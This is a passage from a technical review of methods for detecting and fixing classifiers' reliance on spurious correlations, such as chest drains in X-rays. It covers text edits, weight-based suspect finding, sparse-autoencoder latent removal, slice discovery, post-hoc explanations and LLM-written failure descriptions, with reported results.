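On two collections of film reviews, the test did not flag any of the 13 patterns it could check as used. All were sentiment words such as "excellent", and removing them moved the probability by less than 1 point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result because the task is about sentiment. A simpler explanation may be that edits that have to keep a review positive often replace "excellent" with another word of praise, so the prediction would barely change even if the model relied entirely on such words.

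A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits on MNLI and CivilComments and found that 94 preserved the label and 98 removed the pattern. These errors are too few to explain the large effects on CivilComments. On MNLI, however, 5 of 50 edits changed the label, which could account for part of the smaller effects there.

The patterns also helped repair the models. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the CivilComments patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for groups labelled by people. On HANS, a test set on which word overlap is misleading, the best method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and found that preference was linked to length, formatting and apologetic refusals. These results describe only the data,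 because the search had no target model. UNMASK can't find shortcuts such as topic or writing style, which can't be expressed in a line of code.

### BEE: reading suspects from the weights

Photographs are harder to edit than text, so an auditor needs a good idea of what to change. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look for possible spurious correlations in a classifier's weights instead of its errors. Their method, BEE, applies to a linear layer trained on top of a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. Each class's weights start as the vector for the class's name, and training then moves them. If many photographs of fire trucks include firefighters, the weights for "fire truck" should move towards the vector for "firemen".

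BEE collects phrases from automatically generated captions and removes those related to any of the classes. It then scores each remaining phrase c for each class k:

$$s_{k,c} = w_k\cdot M(c)-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot M(c)$$

M(c) is the phrase's vector. If adding firefighters to a photograph moved its vector by M(c), the term w_k·M(c) would be proportional to the resulting change in the score for class k. BEE therefore estimates the result of an intervention without carrying it out. But the formula uses only the trained weights, without subtracting the initial ones. CLIP probably placed "fire truck" near "firemen" before any training on the new data, and Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that BEE does not show whether a link was learned from that data or was already in CLIP.

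They tested three suspects from ImageNet by generating 1,000 pictures for each prompt and checking them by hand.

| Picture | Correct | Predicted as the linked class |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% (fire truck) |
| Peafowl and firemen | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | 0.0% (crossword) |
| The same breed in the lap of a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
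| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0.0% (American lobster) |
| The same breed near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

The firefighter result is convincing because nearly all the errors went to the predicted class, although no picture contained a fire engine. The evidence for shrimp is weaker because over half of those pictures received some other wrong label, so part of the drop may come from the plate of food making the dog harder to recognize. Testing pictures with an unrelated object added would show how much of the drop this effect explains.

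The size of the effect also depends on the pictures. With 20 peafowl-and-firefighter images from a different generator, accuracy fell to 50%, though every error was again "fire truck". ImageNet classifiers trained without CLIP also made errors on the original pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%, and the newer Swin-B's fell to 81.5%. This suggests the link comes at least partly from ImageNet.

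The medical test used written notes on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. BEE linked the phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the label "no finding", probably because notes on healthy patients often mention the examination and little else. The classifier gave the label "no finding" to a sentence about a chest examination that had found signs of disease. The effect across the dataset was small, as adding "chest examination" to every note lowered the share of patients with findings that the classifier caught by 2.2 percentage points.

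BEE's main advantage is that it can work without exceptions, because the class names indicate what the label should mean. Păduraru and colleagues removed all the exceptions from the Waterbirds training set and penalised weights that linked BEE's phrases to one class more than another. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen phrases. On CelebA it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%. BEE also misses any correlate that the captions omit, and a captioning model trained on everyday photographs might well omit a chest drain.

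### Predicting which cue a classifier will follow

If two cues always occur together in training, can a researcher predict which one the classifier will use? Researchers tested this in 2026 with 37 features of text, including language, the presence of code, and lying. They trained classifiers to separate, for example, Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. For features A and B, they measured the average log-odds with which the classifier followed A instead of B, and found that one number per feature predicted it well:

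$$F_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B$$

The quantity s is called the feature's strength. Strengths calculated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time when the whole language model was fine-tuned, and 96.5% when only a probe on its activations was trained.

For probes, strength mostly reflected how far a feature moved the activations. The lung-and-drain model shows why. If every collapsed lung has a drain and no healthy lung does, the difference between the class averages points along Au + Bv. A probe in that direction gives a collapsed lung without a drain the score

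$$(Au+Bv)\cdot(Au-Bv)=A^2-B^2$$

so it follows the drain whenever B is larger than A. Fine-tuned models followed this rule much less closely. A cue's prominence in the activations is therefore only a rough guide to what a fully trained network will rely on.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made fine-tuned models rely on it more but barely affected probes. Adding exceptions to the training data helped both, and the number of exceptions mattered more than their share of the data. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect either could easily learn some other cue.

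The researchers have limited confidence in these results. AI systems ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. Their biggest concern is the AI-generated text. The main results also come from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label.

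### Removing latents from a biased classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender shortcut from a classifier that read short biographies and predicted whether the person was a nurse or a professor. All the nurses in its training data were women and all the professors were men. The method, SHIFT, first finds the latents that contribute most to the classifier's predictions. A person then inspects each one and sets to zero those that seem irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of 67 latents irrelevant, many of them related to gender.

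The resulting classifier was tested on equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. If it ignores gender, its predictions should match gender only about 50% of the time.

| | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
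| After removing 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that the original classifier relied on gender and that the latents carried most of the signal. Removing neurons worked less well, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced data.

The task was probably too easy to show that the autoencoders were necessary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* found that removing ten latents at the model's input, where they respond to individual words, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training text and training a new classifier gave 93.7% and 89.2%, without an autoencoder. However, someone has to suspect gender before deleting those words, while inspecting latents may reveal the problem.

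Later work automated the method. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human inspector with a language model and found that removing latents improved biased classifiers on two language models. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reported 88.5% worst-group accuracy on the biographies with autoencoders specialised for the subject, compared with 76.0% for general ones. But it used balanced, labelled data to choose the latents, and its figures for the general autoencoder are identical to those Marks and colleagues got from human judgement, so some of the gain may come from the labels.

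*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) turned the procedure into a standard test and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders. The test removes a fixed number of latents, usually 20, and measures how much a biased classifier's accuracy on the intended label improves. For most autoencoder designs, larger dictionaries did worse. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary splits one concept across many latents, so removing 20 leaves some of it behind. A larger dictionary may therefore help less than hoped in separating drains from collapsed lungs, because an auditor might have to find many drain latents instead of one.

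Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, were the exception and generally improved with size. Their advantage appeared on Gemma-2-2B but not on the smaller Pythia-160M. In the same test on Pythia, autoencoders trained with the new method from *Aligned Training* (2026) consistently outperformed a standard autoencoder. In all these tests, the researchers already knew which attribute was spurious.

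### When removal gives the wrong answer

Removing a latent can fail to reveal reliance if the network stores the same evidence in several places. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight latents, one at a time, in a classifier of aircraft photographs. No prediction changed, whereas blurring the input had much larger effects. The study concludes that the latents point to relevant parts of the image but the classifier spreads its evidence across many features and locations. An auditor who removed a single drain latent and saw no change could wrongly clear the model.

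The opposite error occurs when the removed feature also carries information about the label. This can happen if the auditor estimates the drain direction from images of both classes, rather than from a single class as Delzer and Bender advise. If a network encoded the lung but nothing about drains, this estimate would be the lung direction. Removing it would ruin the classifier's accuracy, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on drains.

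The same problem affects the choice of latents. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) removes latents that are more active on average when the correlate is present. In biased data, this can also remove latents that encode the label. The study chooses its cut-off by checking accuracy in each group, which helps limit the damage but requires labels for the correlate.

In Ravuru and Srivastava's film-review experiment, the two kinds of test disagreed sharply. Editing out sentiment words hardly changed BERT's predictions, but erasing the corresponding directions from its activations lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erasure used LEACE, which removes whatever a linear probe could read about an attribute. The directions evidently carried the sentiment that the classifier was supposed to detect. LEACE also lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points,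 but on CivilComments it raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%.

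## What people find when they are shown slices and explanations

An auditor usually thinks to test for drains after looking at misclassified images, heat maps or lists of concepts. Several studies have given such material to people or language models and checked the conclusions they drew.

### Hypotheses written from slices

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices help people correctly identify where a model fails. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on COCO photographs without planting any failures. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, which searches CLIP embeddings, and four from PlaneSpot, which searches the model's own activations. They also added four groups of randomly chosen errors for each object as a baseline, for 60 slices in total.

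Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images, with the model's errors marked, and described one group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "people feeding a giraffe". This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search for photographs that fitted the description and checked them by eye. They counted the hypothesis as correct if

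$$\text{accuracy on the object} - \text{accuracy on the described group} > 0.2$$

They found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the hypotheses. Because the result depends on which photographs the search returns, they also tried two other versions of the test. The table gives the share of correct hypotheses.

| Version of the test | Random errors | PlaneSpot (activations) | Domino (CLIP) |
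|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Comparison with all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Same comparison, different search | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The order was the same each time, but the percentages varied widely. One reason is that CLIP ranks typical pictures highest. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked as most broccoli-like, but in only 58% of all photographs containing it. In the main version, only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant.

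The result is only weak evidence against using activations to find slices. PlaneSpot and Domino differ in their clustering as well as their embeddings, and the study used CLIP to choose the test photographs, which may have favoured Domino. The study also doesn't separate slices caused by spurious correlations from other failures, so it can't show which method would help more with a problem like a classifier's reliance on chest drains.

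### Coherent slices that mislead

The students also marked which of the 20 images fitted their description. On average, 12.9 images fitted for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors. Descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for Domino and PlaneSpot.

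Johnson and colleagues think this happens because slice finders look for errors, so they can collect the few failures from a group that the model usually handles well. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, the model missed 95 who had drains. A finder could return 20 of them as a slice, and "collapsed lungs with a drain" would describe every image. The model misses only 5% of patients with drains and 60% of those without, so an auditor who took the slice to mean that the model does worse on patients with drains would be wrong.

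People also disagreed about what they saw. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. Everyone described one slice as broccoli on pizza, but no two people agreed about another. In a pilot study that allowed freer answers, people often named two groups in one description, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. People may therefore form several hypotheses from a single slice, and each hypothesis needs its own test.

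### Explaining models that rely on a planted artefact

An auditor can use an explanation method, instead of grouping errors, to investigate what influenced a prediction. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation on models with a known fault. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers had added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

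To check that the models relied on these artefacts, the researchers added each artefact to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as reliant if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class linked to the artefact. In normal models, fewer than 10% switched.

The first kind of explanation, feature attribution, produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced a prediction. The researchers compared heat maps using a similarity score on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They asked three questions:

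- **Known artefact:** Does a reliant model's heat map for an image with the artefact resemble an ideal map that highlights only the artefact? A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** Do reliant and normal models give similar heat maps for images without the artefact? A high score is bad, because an auditor who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** Do the two models give similar heat maps for images with the artefact? A high score is bad, because a normal model would look as if it relied on the artefact.

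The table gives the bone-age results for three methods based on gradients and for a fourth, guided backpropagation.

| Comparison | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known artefact | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. Even an auditor who knew about the blur and looked at blurred images would have had trouble confirming that the model used it.

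Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it. In the dog-breed task, heat maps from the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 against the ideal map for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal models. The tag's appearance on a heat map was therefore not evidence that the model relied on it. Guided backpropagation scored best for a known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores.

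The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.37 means that the two heat maps are only weakly similar, but two normal models could also produce different heat maps. An auditor would need to know how much the heat maps of normal models usually differ before treating the score as a warning.

The second kind of explanation, TCAV, trains a linear probe for a chosen concept and measures how a small step in the probe's direction changes the score for a class. When the researchers included the artefact among the concepts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, the results did not differ significantly between models that relied on an artefact and normal models. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than heat maps, but someone has to suggest the right concept to test.

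A related method avoids this requirement by cutting images into segments and treating the segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. If the test image had the artefact, so did more of the top-ranked training images for a model that relied on it. An auditor would therefore need to choose a test image with the artefact and notice what the top-ranked training images had in common.

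### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
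|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw heat maps or TCAV scores without a warning were less willing to recommend the reliant model, but their median answer was still neutral. Influential training images lowered ratings of the normal model just as much, so the images seem to have made people more cautious in general. Only people who got both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the reliant model.

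A misleading explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people studied five examples of a classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw maps that highlighted conspicuous parts of the image without using the classifier, and they predicted less accurately than people who saw no explanation. Heat maps that highlight a tag in a normal model could mislead an auditor in a similar way.

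### Replacing the auditor with a trained classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They replaced the human auditor with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a reliant model or a normal one.

For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image), they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would score 0.5.

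| Dataset and artefact | Heat maps | Influential images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5, so every kind of explanation carried some information about reliance. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when it was given heat maps for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would alert a person.

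The score has a simple connection to the total variation distance used earlier for activations. If E₁ and E₀ are the distributions of explanations from reliant and normal models, no classifier can achieve an accuracy above

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(E_1,E_0)\big)$$

when the two kinds are equally common. An accuracy of 0.80 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.60, apart from sampling error.

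The score also has a clear baseline, unlike the similarity scores. In a test with artificial heat maps, ideal maps had a similarity score of 1.000 for a known artefact, and maps of pure noise had a score of 0.965. The trained classifier was 82% accurate with the ideal maps and 51% with the noise.

The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they define an unknown artefact differently. Cardozo and colleagues did not tell their classifier what the artefact was, but they gave it labelled explanations from 140 models, half of which relied on that artefact. The classifier could learn any consistent difference between the two sets of models, even one that a person would not recognise as a square or a stripe. It also never had to detect a type of artefact that was missing from its training data. A human auditor usually has one model and no labelled examples.

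Both conclusions can be true because the explanations differ in ways people can't readily interpret. A developer could train many models with and without a suspected shortcut and build a detector for it. But if the developer already suspects drains, erasing them from some X-rays would be a simpler test.

### Names from reports and language models

Automatic naming can save people from searching through images, but the names can be wrong in the same ways. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* takes names from the radiologists' reports and other records that accompany X-rays. For each word t, it calculates

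$$\text{score}(t)=\text{average weight of } t \text{ in the error slice}-\text{average weight of } t \text{ in correct cases}$$

where both groups belong to the same class and the weighting favours words that are rare elsewhere. In the pneumothorax classifier with a planted link between support devices and healthy lungs, the top words included "tube" and "line". They named the correlate correctly, even though many of the slice's top images came from outside the planted group.

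The naturally occurring chest-drain failure would be harder to name this way. The missed patients are the ones without a tube, so "tube" would be at the bottom of the list. An auditor would have to read both ends of the list and realise that the absence of a tube mattered.

In the noisy-label case, the study planted wrong labels in frontal X-rays, but the top word was "portable". Portable machines take frontal images, so the word identified the right group by a different attribute. An auditor who took it literally might have attributed the errors to the machine.

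Konforti and colleagues found a similar problem with keywords taken from image captions, which explained errors on a group of women in CelebA with the word "native". The standard name for a group can also be incomplete. On Waterbirds, their network correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone did not explain its errors. One failing slice contained landbirds that the network misclassified as medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, as are nearly all medium-sized birds beside a lake. The misleading cue was therefore the combination of size and background.

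Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measured how well language models describe patterns of failure. They collected questions that other language models had answered wrongly and used existing topic labels to identify the subjects those models struggled with most. They then asked GPT-4o to describe what the errors had in common, and a second model rated how well the closest description matched each known subject, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

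When GPT-4o saw all the errors together, its descriptions received an average rating of about 3.6 across seven tests. An earlier method that first clustered the questions by their embeddings averaged about 2.9. Stringham and colleagues consider a description rated 4 detailed enough to be useful, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead. The ratings are also generous, because incorrect extra descriptions don't lower them. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But the failures were mostly difficult subjects, which are probably easier to name than a spurious correlation.

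People can also misapply a description. In the same study, 20 participants judged whether they should rely on a model for each of 20 questions, before and after learning about its weaknesses. Eighteen improved, although some of the gain could come from seeing the same questions twice. But their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning questions. The participants seem to have matched these questions to descriptions that did not apply.

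### Testing a name before accepting it

Newer systems try to correct bad slice names. *ProbeLLM* (2026) gives a language model nearby successes as well as failures, because a cluster of errors can have several causes or reflect a spurious correlation. *HiBug2* (2025) predicts new failing groups and then measures performance on them. The largest drop it found was 64.6%. In Konforti and colleagues' comparison, HiBug2 had a precision-at-10 of 0.25 on Waterbirds with an ordinary network, less than half of Domino's.

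Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, go further by letting a language model run experiments. Their agent suggests an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and checks the audited model's scores. It then generates new images of the same object with and without the attribute. If the scores don't differ as expected, it revises the description and tries again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

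In one case, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. Among the new images, those of children interacting with the bears scored highest, so the agent changed its explanation. It also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms.

The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with 18 types of planted dependencies, and its descriptions improved with repeated testing. Each model combined an object detector with a separate attribute detector, which makes the dependency cleaner than one a network learns from correlated data. The agent makes its own exceptions, so the approach can work without natural ones, but the image generator must draw the relevant attribute realistically.

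Testing only for lower accuracy would not always catch a wrong name. Suppose the 2,000 patients also differ in the size of the collapse, and the model relies only on drains. The table shows how many patients the model misses.

| | Small collapse | Large collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 20 of 400 (5%) | 75 of 1,500 (5%) |
| No drain | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

A slice finder could return exactly the 60 missed patients without drains. Since 48 of them have a small collapse, an auditor might name the slice "small collapses" and overlook that none of the patients has a drain. New data would seem to support the name, because the model misses 14% of all small collapses and only 6% of large ones. A developer might then collect more X-rays of small collapses, most of them from patients with drains, without fixing the model's reliance on drains.

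To find which attribute causes the errors, the auditor has to vary size and drains separately. Among patients with drains, the error rate is 5% for both sizes, so size is not the cause. Among patients with large collapses, the error rate is 5% with a drain and 60% without one, but only 20 of these patients had no drain. If the audit data contained no such patients, the auditor would have to erase drains from other X-rays to make the same comparison.
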